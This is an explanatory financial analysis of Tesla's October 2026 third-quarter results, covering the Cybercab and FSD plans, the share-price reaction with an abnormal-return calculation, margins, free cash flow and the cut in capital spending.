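# How investors reacted to Tesla's turn to AI and robotaxis in October 2026

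## What Tesla told investors in October 2026

Tesla is an American maker of electric cars and large storage batteries. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, tells investors that its future lies in artificial intelligence: driverless taxis, the software that steers them, humanoid robots, and chips. Cars still brought in $20.6 billion of its $28.0 billion revenue in the three months to the end of September, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, a report by 苏 (2026) for the Chinese portal Tencent News. So when Tesla published those results on 21 October 2026, investors had to judge both a carmaker with falling profit and a set of AI businesses that earned very little.

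### What Tesla sells

Tesla's car range has become narrow. The Model 3 saloon and the Model Y sport utility vehicle made up 478,237 of the 486,532 cars it delivered in the quarter, or 98%. Fortune reported in January 2026 that Tesla was ending the older and more expensive Model S and Model X. Buyers then rushed to get the Model X, but Axios' *Tesla EV sales "underwhelming" as Elon Musk pivots to AI* (2026) still gave a mostly unfavourable account of first-quarter sales as a whole. Tesla is also phasing out the Cybertruck, an angular steel pickup, according to Digital Journal's *Musk's futuristic Cybertruck rolls toward exit* (2026). But it has started building the Semi, an electric lorry, on a high-volume line in Nevada, and on 15 October it showed a new Roadster, a sports car priced in the hundreds of thousands of dollars that it plans to produce from 2028.

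Tesla also sells driving software under the name Full Self-Driving, or FSD, and owners pay for it by subscription. With FSD (Supervised), the version that owners can get today, a person in the driving seat must watch the road and be ready to take over. With unsupervised FSD, nobody has to. Potter, in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*, notes that full autonomy still depends on software that Tesla has not shipped to owners. (Motor1, the site that published Potter's article, has also reported that Tesla renamed the product in Europe after regulators called the name misleading.)

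How much the software can earn depends heavily on whether a driver must supervise it. A driver may pay a monthly fee for the convenience of a supervised car, while an unsupervised car can carry paying passengers all day with no driver's wage to cover. Tesla's subscription growth comes from the supervised version, which had 1.74 million active subscriptions at the end of September, 67% more than a year earlier.

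A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no human driver. Tesla's ride-hailing service is called Robotaxi, with a capital R. Tesla designed the Cybercab for driverless use, with two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. A passenger cannot take over from the software, so the car is useless unless the software can drive unsupervised. Cybercabs began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026.

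Optimus is a humanoid robot that Tesla is developing and preparing to manufacture. Musk believes it will be the "biggest product ever", according to *Tesla Stock Traded Its Affordable Car Dream For An AI Moonshot* (2026), by the investment research site Trefis. Tesla also designs its own AI chips, and Terafab is its project to build a factory for them. On the October call, Musk named the Robotaxi service, Optimus and Terafab as the main lines of growth for the medium and long term, according to *特斯拉财报会* (2026), an account of the call by the Chinese financial portal 东方财富网. Musk also said demand for Tesla's storage batteries was strong.

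### What the turn to AI means in practice

Trefis quotes Tesla's managers as saying that they now treat FSD as the product and the vehicle as "only the delivery mechanism". Tesla's spending has changed too. It began the year by putting $2 billion into xAI, Musk's separate AI company, and dropping the Model S and Model X. It planned more than $25 billion of capital expenditure (factories, equipment and computing hardware) for 2026. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results*, linked the fall in third-quarter operating income to rising spending on AI and Optimus. Kalmowitz (2026), in *Elon Musk Changes Tune On 'Cautious' Robotaxi Rollout*, had already blamed AI spending for a fall in Tesla's net income in July.

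Sceptics think the new description hides the old business. In *Tesla Is Just A Car Company*, McIntyre (2026) complains that Musk spent the October call on robotaxis, AI and robots and passed quickly over a car business that is losing ground in China, the world's largest market for electric vehicles. Nobody disputes that most of Tesla's revenue still comes from cars. Bulls, the investors who think the AI businesses justify Tesla's price, reply that a share is a claim on future profits, and that the present mix of revenue is a poor guide to those profits. One quarter's accounts can't settle the disagreement, but they do show how much Tesla is giving up now in pursuit of later profits.

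### Consensus, adjusted earnings and price targets

Investors usually judge a result against what they expected, rather than by whether it rose or fell, because the share price already reflects their expectations. The usual measure of expectations is the consensus, the average of analysts' forecasts. The day before Tesla reported, Lambert (2026) gave the consensus in *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2026 earnings preview* as $28.1 billion of revenue and earnings of $0.45 a share.

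The revenue consensus depends on whose forecasts are averaged. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla Q3 2026* (2026) put it at $28.02 billion, and 苏 put it at $27.9 billion. Tesla reported $28.05 billion, which was above both figures but slightly below a third, so the word "beat" in a headline about that quarter's revenue doesn't mean much.

Earnings per share is a company's profit divided by the number of its shares. Analysts usually forecast adjusted earnings per share, which leaves out items such as stock-based pay (the shares and options a company gives its staff). Supporters of excluding this pay argue that it uses no cash in the quarter, but critics argue that it is still a cost to shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company. Tesla earned $0.48 a share on the adjusted measure, three cents more than the consensus forecast, but only $0.22 under standard accounting rules. Net profit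 under the standard rules was lower than analysts expected, so a reporter could accurately write either that Tesla had beaten expectations or that it had missed them.

A price target is the share price that an analyst expects, usually in twelve months' time. Tesla's shares closed at $386.47 on 21 October, a few hours before the earnings call. An analyst who set a hypothetical target of $500 that evening would have been forecasting a rise of about 29%. Price targets are opinions about what other investors will pay. They are unrelated to the targets that Tesla's managers set, which are dates by which the managers hope to have done something.

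### The Cybercab: an aim for the end of the year

On an earnings call, executives present the quarter's results and take questions from analysts and shareholders. Much of what they say is about the future, and how much investors can rely on a statement often depends on its exact verb.

When asked when customers would get a Cybercab, Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of engineering, said "we're trying to get to customers by the end of this year" (Hogan, *'End Of The Year': Tesla Says Cybercab Customer Deliveries Will Begin Soon*). He added that the cars then coming off the line in Texas were all going into Tesla's own fleet. The headlines of Hogan's and Potter's articles both presented this aim as something Tesla will do, so an investor who read only the headlines would have seen a firmer promise than Moravy gave.

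Potter reports that Tesla also called the first deliveries "small" and presented them as a pilot to learn how ownership, delivery and fleet management work once the cars leave its direct control. Neither Potter nor Hogan gives a number of cars. Without one, Tesla could meet its target by delivering a few cars in the last week of December, which would indicate almost nothing about sales in 2027.

Musk then narrowed it further, saying that the Cybercab would primarily be "transport as a service" and that the "vast majority" would be "essentially Tesla-owned". People could own the Model 3, the Model Y and the Roadster instead. Hogan was struck by the change. Musk had long told owners that a Tesla could pay for itself by giving rides on the company's app, and private ownership for under $30,000 was a large part of the original pitch for the Cybercab.

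The change of plan matters more to an investor than the delivery date. If Tesla sells a Cybercab, it receives the price once and the buyer bears the risk that the car sits idle. If Tesla keeps the car, it collects every fare over the car's life, but it has to pay to build the car and then charge, clean, maintain and dispatch it. Keeping the cars could bring in far more per car, but Tesla would have to spend far more of its own money first. Hogan thinks dedicated fleets make sense because Tesla's competitors run their robotaxis that way.

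Tesla's software schedule also makes it difficult to sell the car to anyone in 2026. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, has set an internal target of the second quarter of 2027 for an unsupervised version of FSD. A customer who received a Cybercab in December would own a car without a steering wheel months before the planned release of the software that would let owners' cars drive themselves. Tesla could avoid this by limiting customers' cars to places where its own taxis already drive themselves, or by releasing the software early for the Cybercab alone. Hogan leaves open how, or whether, an owner could drive the car. A federal safety regulator was also asking whether the car met the existing rules.

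The 2027 date shows how a target can come to sound like a promise as people repeat it. Potter calls it an internal target, but Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, says that Tesla was promising unsupervised FSD in customers' cars in 2027. The question Tesla skipped was about upgrades for cars with Hardware 3, an older version of its on-board computer, and was among the five that shareholders most wanted answered. The date means little to owners of those cars until they know whether their computers can run the software.

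Musk also announced that the Cybercab would launch in Dallas, its second city after Austin. Hogan gives the timing as "soon". The Dallas plan is more credible than the plan for customer deliveries, because Tesla would be using its own cars to repeat what it already does in Austin. As of 21 October, however, only the paid rides in Austin had happened. Musk had been more guarded earlier in the year. In January, Fortune reported, he predicted an "agonizingly slow" rollout for both the Cybercab and Optimus.

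### The claim that demand exceeded production

The other announcement that drew headlines was about ordinary cars. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla vehicle demand exceeding production*, reported that Musk described demand as well above what Tesla could build and named FSD as the biggest reason. This claim was about the present, and readers can check part of it against Tesla's figures.

Several of Tesla's figures support Musk. Tesla delivered about 22,000 more cars in the quarter than it made, and its stock of unsold cars fell from 15 days' supply to 11. It reported its largest backlog of passenger-car orders in four years. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the limit on deliveries to a battery shortage, not weak demand.

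Other figures fit less well with Musk's claim that demand exceeded production. Deliveries were 2% lower than a year before, and the average selling price fell, which one would not expect if Tesla had many more buyers than cars. Tesla was also building the Model 3 and Model Y at a rate of about 1.83 million a year, roughly 81% of their listed capacity of at least 2.25 million. Demand may well have exceeded production in the quarter, but production was below capacity. If batteries were the constraint, the test of Musk's claim will be whether sales rise once Tesla has more of them.

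The part about FSD is harder to check. More than three quarters of the new cars that Tesla delivered in North America came with an FSD subscription, nearly 20 percentage points more than in the previous quarter. But those figures don't show how many of the buyers would have chosen a different car without it.

### A smaller spending forecast, and a puzzle

In its October quarterly filing, Tesla lowered its forecast of capital expenditure for 2026 from over $25 billion to over $20 billion (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*). Tesla is not bound by this forecast and can spend more or less. But Trefis had cited the $25 billion plan as proof that Tesla was serious about its turn to AI, and anyone who had accepted that argument now had a reason to question how fast it would happen. The News International's *Tesla drops as spending cuts raise questions about AI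 and robotics plans* (2026) linked the lower forecast to a 5% fall in the shares before the market opened on 22 October.

Apart from that early fall, the reaction was mild for a company whose quarterly profit had just dropped by 43%. Less than a week later, Jadeja (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Profit Fell 43% and the Stock Held Up. Here's Why* that investors had "barely flinched". One reason is that analysts had already expected most of the drop. They had forecast net profit of about $815 million, a fall of roughly 41%, and Tesla reported $787 million.

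This explains why investors stayed calm that day, but not why the share price was so high. Tesla had just earned 22 cents a share in three months, yet most holders saw no reason to sell at $386.47. They must have been counting on much larger profits than Tesla's cars were producing. The businesses that are supposed to supply those profits had Cybercabs in one city, a second city on the way and a set of target dates.

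## How the share price moved, and why the cause is hard to isolate

Tesla's shares closed at $386.47 on 21 October, before the company released its results. The New York market closes at 4 pm, and Lambert's report on the results appeared at 4:08 pm. Some investors traded after hours, when there are fewer buyers and sellers, but the first full session after the results was Thursday 22 October. Confusing the two days makes the reaction look milder than it was.

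### Closing prices in October

| Date | News | Close | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fri 2 October | Tesla reports third-quarter deliveries | near $371 (undated quote) | unclear |
| Thu 15 October | Tesla shows the new Roadster | $362.44 | unclear |
| Fri 16 October | | $354.72 | −2.1% |
| Mon 19 October | | $368.06 | +3.8% |
| Tue 20 October | SpaceX's earnings call, in the evening | $373.71 | +1.5% |
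| Wed 21 October | Tesla's results, after the close | $386.47 | +3.4% |
| Thu 22 October | First full session after the results | below $375 | down over 3% |
| Fri 23 October | | about $372 | little changed |
| Mon 26 October | Barclays upgrades Tesla | about $392 | about +5% |
| Tue 27 October | ARK Invest repeats its long-term target | $407.46 | +4% |

The closes from 15 to 20 October come from *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Stock Falls 2.1%* (Rich, 2026) and *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Shares Climb 1.5%* (Garza, 2026). The entry for 2 October is the least reliable because the price, $370.59, is undated. Google showed it beside an analyst's rating from that date, but it could be from later in the month. It gives a rough price level and cannot show how investors reacted to the delivery report.

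Tesla's shares fell "over 3 percent" on 22 October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026). The next two closes can be estimated from later reports. StockStory's *Why Tesla (TSLA) stock is trading up today* (2026) reported a 6.16% gain to $395.15 on Monday 26 October, which puts Friday's close near $372. The shares rose 4% to close at $407.46 on Tuesday 27 October, which puts Monday's close at about $392. Phillips (2026) reported Tuesday's close a day later, in *Tesla Closed Up 4% at $407*.

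By Friday 23 October the price was within about $2 of where it had stood before the SpaceX call. It then rose more than 9% in two sessions, during which Tesla published no new financial results. The largest moves of the month therefore came several days after the results.

### Where the fall of 0.91% comes from

Jadeja wrote that the shares closed at $386.47 the day Tesla reported and that they "slid only 0.91% on earnings day", but these figures can't both describe the same session. IT之家's *路透社：特斯拉AI转型承压，2026全年支出目标降幅约20%* (2026) confirms that the shares closed at $386.47 on 21 October, and they rose 3.4% that day.

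The 0.91% fall is consistent with trading partway through Thursday 22 October. Jadeja also gives a midday price of $382.90, 0.92% below the previous close. By the end of the session, the fall was more than three times as large. The claim that investors "barely flinched" appeared on 27 October, but it relied on a price from the middle of the 22nd.

Tesla's share price swung a good deal that session, so the reported move depends on when the price was checked. The stock was down 5% before the market opened, according to Reuters' *Tesla drops as spending pullback clouds AI, robotics ambitions* (2026). It fell more than 3% after the open but had turned positive by 10:07 am New York time, according to 东方财富网's *特斯拉转涨 此前一度跌超3%* (2026). A little after noon it was down 3.1% at $374.58, according to Kearing's *Tesla (NASDAQ:TSLA) Stock Price Down 3.1%* (2026).

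Kearing also counts 51.2 million shares traded by then, slightly more than Tesla's average for a whole day. On 20 October, before either company's call, volume had been 40% below average. So investors did react to the results, with heavy buying as well as selling, and the price was about 3% lower than the day before.

### The abnormal return, step by step

Part of that 3% had nothing to do with Tesla. Shares fell across the market on 22 October, and Tesla would probably have fallen too if it had published nothing. Economists try to remove this part with a figure called the abnormal return:

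abnormal return = actual return − (alpha + beta × market return)

The expression in brackets is an estimate of how the share price would have moved that day without news about the company. An analyst calculates it as follows.

1. Take the share's daily returns over a period before the event, often several months to a year, and the returns of a market index on the same days.
2. Fit a straight line through the pairs. Its slope is beta, the percentage by which the share tends to move when the market moves 1%. Its intercept is alpha, the share's average return on a day when the market is flat.
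3. Put the market's return on the day of the event into the line to get the expected return.
4. Subtract the expected return from the actual one.

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, returned −1.21% on 22 October, according to Xinhua. CapEdge's *Tesla, Inc. Share Price* gave Tesla's beta as 1.92 in the spring of 2026, which means its shares tended to move nearly twice as far as the market. Alpha can be set to zero because it is tiny over a single day. A share that beat the market by 25% a year would have an alpha of only about 0.1% a day. Tesla's expected return is then 1.92 × −1.21%, or −2.3%. Its actual return was −3.1% by Kearing's figure, so the abnormal return is −3.1% − (−2.3%), or about −0.8%.

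By this calculation, the market accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall, but that fraction depends heavily on the choice of index and beta, as the table shows. Only the beta of 1.92 is an estimate; the others are illustrative.

| Index | Index return | Beta | Expected return for Tesla | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.21% | 1.0 | −1.2% | −1.9% |
| S&P 500 | −1.21% | 1.92 | −2.3% | −0.8% |
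| Nasdaq Composite | −2.60% | 1.0 | −2.6% | −0.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −2.60% | 1.4 | −3.6% | +0.5% |

An analyst could defend using either the S&P 500 or the Nasdaq Composite as the benchmark. The Nasdaq Composite contains more technology companies, and it fell twice as far. If it is the benchmark, Tesla's abnormal return is positive for any beta above about 1.2, which would mean that the news from Tesla had helped the shares.

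A broad index was also a poor benchmark for Tesla on 22 October. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) called it the S&P 500's worst day since July and attributed the fall to another "shudder for AI stocks". Yet six of the index's 11 sectors rose. Technology fell 3% while consumer staples gained 3.11%, so the S&P 500's 1.21% fall averaged sectors moving in opposite directions. Tesla fell by almost the same amount as the technology sector. If investors value Tesla largely for its AI businesses, a general loss of faith in AI is news about Tesla, and subtracting the market's move from Tesla's removes some of the effect of that news.

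The abnormal return of 0.8% is well within the usual daily movement of Tesla's shares. *Tesla Inc. (TSLA) — Price History*, a page of statistics on the share, put its volatility at 46.72% a year in the 12 months to 21 August. Dividing by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives a typical daily move of about 2.9%, or about 2.8% without July's one-day crash. Even the full fall of 3.1% was therefore close to an ordinary day's move. On 21 August alone the shares rose 5.14%.

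### Four pieces of news and one price

Even if −0.8% were exactly right, it would still be the sum of the effects of the earnings, the Cybercab announcements, the lower spending plan, the merger talk and anything else investors learned overnight. The earnings might have added 2%, while the spending plan took away 2% and the merger talk 0.8%. Or the first three might have had no effect. The total is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from one day's price which happened.

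It is also debatable whether each piece of news raised or lowered the share price. Adjusted earnings beat the consensus forecast, but net profit fell short of it. The Cybercab news included a second city, but also Musk's remark that Tesla would keep most of the cars. Reuters noted that lower spending had produced a surprise cash surplus. J.P. Morgan analysts led by Rajat Gupta expected investors to have "mixed feelings" because the delay in spending saves cash now but may postpone the businesses that are supposed to justify the share price.

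The merger talk is the easiest to date. On the SpaceX call, Musk said that both companies had formed special committees of independent directors to consider a deal, which he thought was a good idea. Tesla rose 3.4% the next day, 21 October, before publishing its results that evening. That makes the day's move better evidence of how investors reacted to the merger news than the 22 October move is of how they reacted to the results, but it could still have had other causes. SpaceX had also just reported its first profitable quarter, and its own shares rallied. Some investors may have bought Tesla because they expected good results. The rise was also only slightly more than a typical day's move, and the shares had risen 3.8% on the Monday, before either call.

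On Thursday SpaceX fell more than 9% and lost all it had gained on Wednesday. Tesla lost nearly all of its own gain, according to the headline of the German market report *Roboter statt Autos* (2026). The two shares may have moved together because investors were changing their minds about a merger. But investors were selling shares in AI companies of every kind that day. Meta fell about 7% although its revenue beat expectations, and the main index of chip makers fell nearly 6%.

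The yield on ten-year US government bonds also had its largest one-day drop of the year on 22 October. Lower yields normally raise the value of distant profits, and most of Tesla's hoped-for profits lie far in the future. The drop should therefore have supported the share price while the sell-off in AI shares pushed it down.

Minute-by-minute prices would help a little to isolate the cause. Any move between the release of the results and the start of the call would reflect the written figures, and later moves would reflect what Musk and the other executives said. But these prices still wouldn't separate the effect of the spending plan from that of the earnings, and a few orders can make prices jump in after-hours trading.

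### July and September

The shares fell much further in July than in October, although the drop in profit was far smaller. They lost 14.52% in one session after the second-quarter results, according to Jadeja, or about five times a typical daily move. CNA's *Tesla shares fall as Musk touts ambitious* (2026) put second-quarter profit at $1.1 billion, about 5% less than a year before. In October, Tesla reported a 43% fall in profit, but the drop in the shares was fairly ordinary for a bad day. Expectations account for much of the difference, since adjusted earnings missed the forecasts in July and beat them in October.

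Analysts' explanations are harder to reconcile. In July they blamed high spending. 智通财经's *特斯拉(TSLA.US)绩后股价暴跌超13% 华尔街称AI投资拖累利润及现金流 机器人业务成估值关键* (2026) collected their views while the shares were down more than 13%. Gupta said that rising investment in AI was still lowering Tesla's profit forecasts, and Andrew Percoco of Morgan Stanley thought the investment necessary but worried about the cash it used. In October Tesla spent less than analysts expected, and the lower spending was given as the reason for another fall in the shares.

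Both accounts could be right. Investors want Tesla to build its AI businesses quickly and also to stop burning cash, so any change of plan disappoints them on one count. But an explanation that fits a fall after either higher or lower spending is very hard to disprove, and reporters have to give some reason within minutes of a move. The main evidence for the spending explanation in October is that the shares fell after Tesla lowered its forecast, but they also fell after everything else it announced that evening.

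The September case is simpler. On 3 September, the day the Cybercab joined the Austin service, Tesla rose 5% to $376.37. *Tesla Falls 3% as Cybercab Launch Leaves Deployment Questions Unanswered* (Moadel, 2026) reported that the shares were down about 3%, at $363.80, early the next morning. A fund that tracks the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange was flat, so nearly all of the fall was abnormal, and the Cybercab launch was the one obvious piece of news.

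Moadel's explanation is that buyers had already bid up the shares in expectation of a strong event, and Tesla then disclosed few details about how many cars it would deploy. The article's disappointing news that Tesla had registered only 45 Cybercabs in Texas dates from the day before the launch. If investors knew it by then, it can't explain why they sold on the Friday, though the lack of new detail could. The shares were still up about 1.5% over the two days, and the $363.80 price is from early trading, not the close.

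The shares rose and fell similarly around the October results. In both cases, a headline covering only the second day ("Tesla falls 3%") leaves out the rise just before it.

### What a small move means

A share price that already reflects investors' expectations moves when those expectations change. In a made-up example, Tesla will be worth $1,000 a share if its robotaxis succeed and $100 if they fail, and investors put the chance of success at 30%. Ignoring the wait for the outcome, a share is worth 0.3 × $1,000 + 0.7 × $100, or $370. If a set of results leaves the chance at 30%, the price stays at $370, even though investors think failure is more than twice as likely as success. A steady price therefore doesn't show that investors approve of the plan.

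In the same example, even a one-point drop in the chance of success, from 30% to 29%, lowers the share price by $9, or 2.4%. An abnormal return of −0.8% would correspond to a drop of about a third of a percentage point. So investors seem to have learned little in October that changed their view of Tesla on balance, though some may have become much more hopeful and others much less so.

Share price changes over longer periods reveal more about what investors think of the company, but they also have more causes. Reuters calculated that by 21 October Tesla's shares had fallen about 14% since the start of the year, while the Nasdaq had risen roughly 15%. The quiet response to one set of results did not reverse Tesla's decline relative to other technology companies.

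### The rise after 23 October, and early December

The rally began on Monday 26 October. Less than half an hour after the open, the shares were up 5.8%, at their highest since 16 July, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉股价上涨5.8%，为7月16日以来新高* (2026). They were above every price of the week before the July results, so they had recovered their losses from the July crash.

The British bank Barclays upgraded Tesla that day and called a merger with SpaceX a key part of the case for the shares. Phillips attributes part of Tuesday's further 4% rise to ARK Invest, an American fund manager, which repeated its long-term target for Tesla. Unlike the Barclays upgrade, the repeated target was not a change of view, so it is a weak explanation for a rise of that size.

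The close of $407.46 is a poor guide to Tesla's share price in early December, because AI shares fell in November. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) reported that the market tumbled again on worries that the AI boom might be over. In such a month, a share with a beta near 2 would normally fall about twice as far as the market, unless company news supported its price.

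## How the car and energy businesses pay for the AI spending

Tesla's revenue was almost unchanged, at $28.046 billion in the third quarter of 2026 compared with $28.095 billion a year earlier. Gross profit rose by about 9%, but operating income fell by 56% and net profit by 43%, mainly because Tesla spent $1.13 billion more on research and development.

### How gross profit rose while net profit fell

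Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells, such as materials and factory wages. Operating income is gross profit minus the cost of research, sales and administration. Net profit also accounts for interest, investment gains and losses, and tax.

| $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 28.10 | 28.05 | −0.05 |
| Gross profit | 5.05 | 5.49 | +0.44 |
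| Research and development | 1.63 | 2.76 | +1.13 |
| Other operating expenses | 1.80 | 2.01 | +0.21 |
| Operating income | 1.62 | 0.72 | −0.90 |
| Interest, investments and tax (net) | −0.25 | +0.07 | +0.32 |
| Net profit | 1.37 | 0.79 | −0.58 |

(The rows for other operating expenses and for interest, investments and tax are simply the differences between the lines around them.)

Tesla's research spending increased by more than twice the amount that its gross profit did, rising from 5.8% of revenue a year ago to 9.8%. It is hard to say how much of that is for AI. According to 金融界's *现金流回正、资本开支砍20%，特斯拉把钱押给AI和机器人！* (2026), an account of the results on a Chinese financial portal, Tesla reports no separate AI revenue, although its AI spending shows up in research, capital expenditure and infrastructure.

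Stock-based pay affected the headline profit figure almost as much. Adjusted profit, which excludes it, fell by only 4%, to $1.70 billion, or $0.48 a share, which beat the consensus. That was a drop of roughly $0.07 billion, compared with almost $0.6 billion for net profit, and nearly all of the difference comes from items that the adjusted figure excludes. The largest is stock-based pay, which Lambert puts at $1.17 billion for the quarter. Shares given to researchers count as a research cost, so part of the extra $1.13 billion in research spending may have used no cash.

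Tesla's operating margin, which is operating income as a share of revenue, partly recovered in the third quarter of 2026. It rose to 2.6% from 1.4% in the second quarter, but was still below the 5.8% of a year earlier. Net profit fell from $1.1 billion in the second quarter to $0.79 billion in the third. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives operating income of only $0.4 billion for the second quarter, so most of that quarter's net profit came from outside its operations. An investor who looked only at net profit would therefore have thought the business was getting worse.

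### What the cars and batteries earned

Cars supplied about $3.8 billion, or 69%, of the third quarter's gross profit, based on car revenue of $20.56 billion and the 18.5% margin that 金融界 reports. The energy business supplied about $0.95 billion. The remaining $0.7 billion or so came from services such as repairs, charging and used cars, where revenue grew 33% to $4.61 billion, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026).

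Tesla (2026) announced 486,532 deliveries on 2 October, about 5% above the consensus of 461,974. Deliveries fell 2% from a year before, but American tax credits, which have since ended, supported sales in 2025. KSL's *Tesla posts surprise positive cash flow on lower-than-expected AI spending*, a Reuters report, says that high petrol prices have raised demand for electric cars, especially in Europe, and that Tesla is on course for its first annual increase in deliveries in three years.

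Tesla's gross margin on cars, excluding regulatory credits, also rose from 15.4% to 18.1%, even though the average selling price fell. Tesla sells these credits to other carmakers that need them to meet emissions rules, and they cost it almost nothing to produce. Income from them fell by about 73% in a year, to $113 million.

The energy results are more mixed. Tesla deployed 13.7 gigawatt-hours of storage, up from 12.5 a year before, but Lambert notes that analysts had expected about 15.9. Energy revenue fell by 16% to $2.88 billion. Revenue per unit of storage therefore fell by about 23%, though this is only a rough figure because energy revenue also includes solar power. Orders and the backlog were both at record levels. Vaibhav Taneja, Tesla's chief financial officer, described demand from data centres for the Megapack, Tesla's largest battery, as extremely strong, so other companies'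 spending on AI is helping to pay for Tesla's. Musk said that Tesla had nearly sold out its 2027 capacity.

### Whether a one-off lifted the margin

Tesla's overall gross margin rose from 16.8% in the second quarter to 19.6% in the third, a large increase for one quarter. The increase could have come from a one-time item, such as a tariff refund or a reduction in the money set aside for repairs.

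Tesla attributes the improvement to a better mix of regions and models and more revenue from FSD subscriptions. 金融界 mentions no one-off gain, and regulatory credits do not explain the improvement, because Tesla earned less from them than in the second quarter. Tesla's explanation is reasonable for the cars, whose margin without credits rose by 1.8 percentage points from the second quarter. That increase is worth about $0.37 billion on Tesla's car revenue.

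But the energy margin rose from about 20% to 33%, which added another $0.37 billion to gross profit. Regions, car models and driving software don't explain that rise. Together, the two improvements account for nearly all of the $0.75 billion increase in gross profit from the second quarter. If the energy margin had stayed at 20%, Tesla's operating income would have been about $0.34 billion, or 1.2% of revenue, slightly worse than in the second quarter.

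There is no evidence of a one-off, but the recovery in operating profit depends on an energy margin that Tesla has not yet shown it can keep. The second quarter may also have been unusual, with 33% closer to normal. The fourth-quarter energy margin will be more informative than the overall margin.

### Why Tesla had cash left over

Tesla's operations brought in $6.26 billion of cash in the third quarter, and the company spent $4.73 billion on capital expenditure. The remaining $1.53 billion, its free cash flow, was 62% less than a year earlier, but analysts had expected it to be about negative $4.9 billion.

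Tesla's free cash flow beat analysts' forecast by about $6.4 billion, and most of the surprise came from operations. Analysts expected $7.5 billion of capital expenditure, by KSL's figures, and Tesla spent $2.8 billion less. Operations brought in some $3.7 billion more cash than the two forecasts together implied. Thomas Monteiro, an analyst at Investing.com, told Reuters that the surprise came from spending billions less than planned, and not from stronger profits. He is right about profits, but he overstates the effect of lower spending.

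Much of that extra cash came from temporary changes in working capital, which is roughly the money tied up in unsold goods and customers' unpaid bills, minus what the company owes its suppliers. Tesla freed up cash by delivering more cars than it built, which reduced its inventory. Paying suppliers later has the same effect. Lambert shows that changes in working capital added $2.59 billion in the quarter. Without them, free cash flow would have been about −$1.06 billion, almost the same as the second quarter's −$1.09 billion. Tesla can't repeat this every quarter, because its inventory is limited and it must eventually pay its suppliers.

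Tesla's cash capital expenditure for the quarter leaves out equipment and construction it had not yet paid for. That unpaid amount rose from $2.63 billion at the end of June to $3.67 billion at the end of September. Adding the $1.04 billion increase to the cash Tesla paid gives about $5.8 billion for the quarter. The build-out was slower than analysts expected, but it slowed less than the cash figure suggests.

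This spending does not put Tesla in danger of running out of money. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, lists $17.9 billion of cash and $27.6 billion of short-term investments, a total of $45.4 billion. That would pay for more than two years of capital expenditure at $20 billion a year, even if operations brought in nothing. The total has grown by $1.4 billion since December, but over the same nine months Tesla's unpaid bills from suppliers and other accrued liabilities grew by $7.8 billion.

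### The cut from $25 billion to $20 billion

Tesla has changed its capital spending forecast for 2026 twice. In January it expected to spend about $20 billion. In April it raised the figure to more than $25 billion, and Capital Brief's *‘Very significant increase’* quotes Musk telling investors to expect much higher capital expenditure as Tesla invested in AI, robots and chips. Taneja repeated the figure in July, after a quarter in which Tesla spent a record $5.79 billion, according to S&P Global's *Tesla shares slide as multibillion-dollar capex surge commences* (2026). In October Tesla lowered the forecast to more than $20 billion.

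Tesla put the lower figure in its quarterly filing but not in its letter to shareholders, so Lambert's headline says that it made the cut "quietly". That is a little unfair, because 凤凰网 reports that executives also gave the figure on the earnings call.

By then Tesla could hardly have met its old plan to spend $25 billion. It had spent $13.0 billion in nine months and would have had to spend about $12 billion in the last quarter, more than double its quarterly record. The new forecast requires about $7 billion that quarter, which would still be a record.

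Taneja's explanation, according to 凤凰网, was that Tesla was managing its capital efficiently and planned to pay for capital expenditure mainly out of operating cash flow. The plan to use operating cash flow may explain more than the efficiency. Tesla's operations brought in about $11 billion over the second and third quarters, or $22 billion at an annual rate, which would cover $20 billion of capital expenditure but not $25 billion. If Tesla does intend to keep its capital expenditure within its operating cash flow, the cash from its car and energy businesses limits how fast it can build everything else.

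BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026) reports that Tesla did not say what it would spend less on, so investors could read the cut in two ways. Tesla may be saving money by building the same factories and data centres for less, or by dropping something it didn't need. Or the AI build-out may be late, and Tesla will have to spend the money in 2027 instead. Haris Khurshid, chief investment officer of Karobaar Capital, said investors needed to know whether the spending had only moved between quarters or the projects were running well behind. Ryan Lee of Direxion, a firm that sells funds tied to Tesla's shares, thought the lower figure looked less "all-in" on AI than one would expect of Musk.

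The evidence leans towards delay. Tesla would probably have said so if it had found a cheaper way to build its data centres, and it named no such saving. CFO Dive reported that in July Taneja expected capital expenditure to grow for the next two or three years, and in October Tesla still listed the same projects: robotaxis, Optimus, chip-making, solar factories and computing. Tesla also kept its goal of 400 megawatts of computing power for AI training by the end of the year. A delay of a few months need not be serious, since equipment can arrive in January instead of December without changing the finished factory.

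Tesla's 2027 spending plan should help to show whether the company saved the missing $5 billion or only postponed spending it. If the plan includes that amount on top of the growth Taneja already expected, Tesla postponed it. If it doesn't, and Tesla still meets its target dates, the saving was real.

### Investment or a permanent cost

Musk said in July that Tesla's investments would bring "incredible returns". If he is right, today's accounts understate what the company can earn. Bulls can argue that if research spending had stayed at last year's $1.63 billion, operating income would have been about $1.85 billion, or 6.6% of revenue, up from 5.8% a year ago. On this view, the car and energy businesses are healthy, and Tesla is choosing to spend their profits on something larger.

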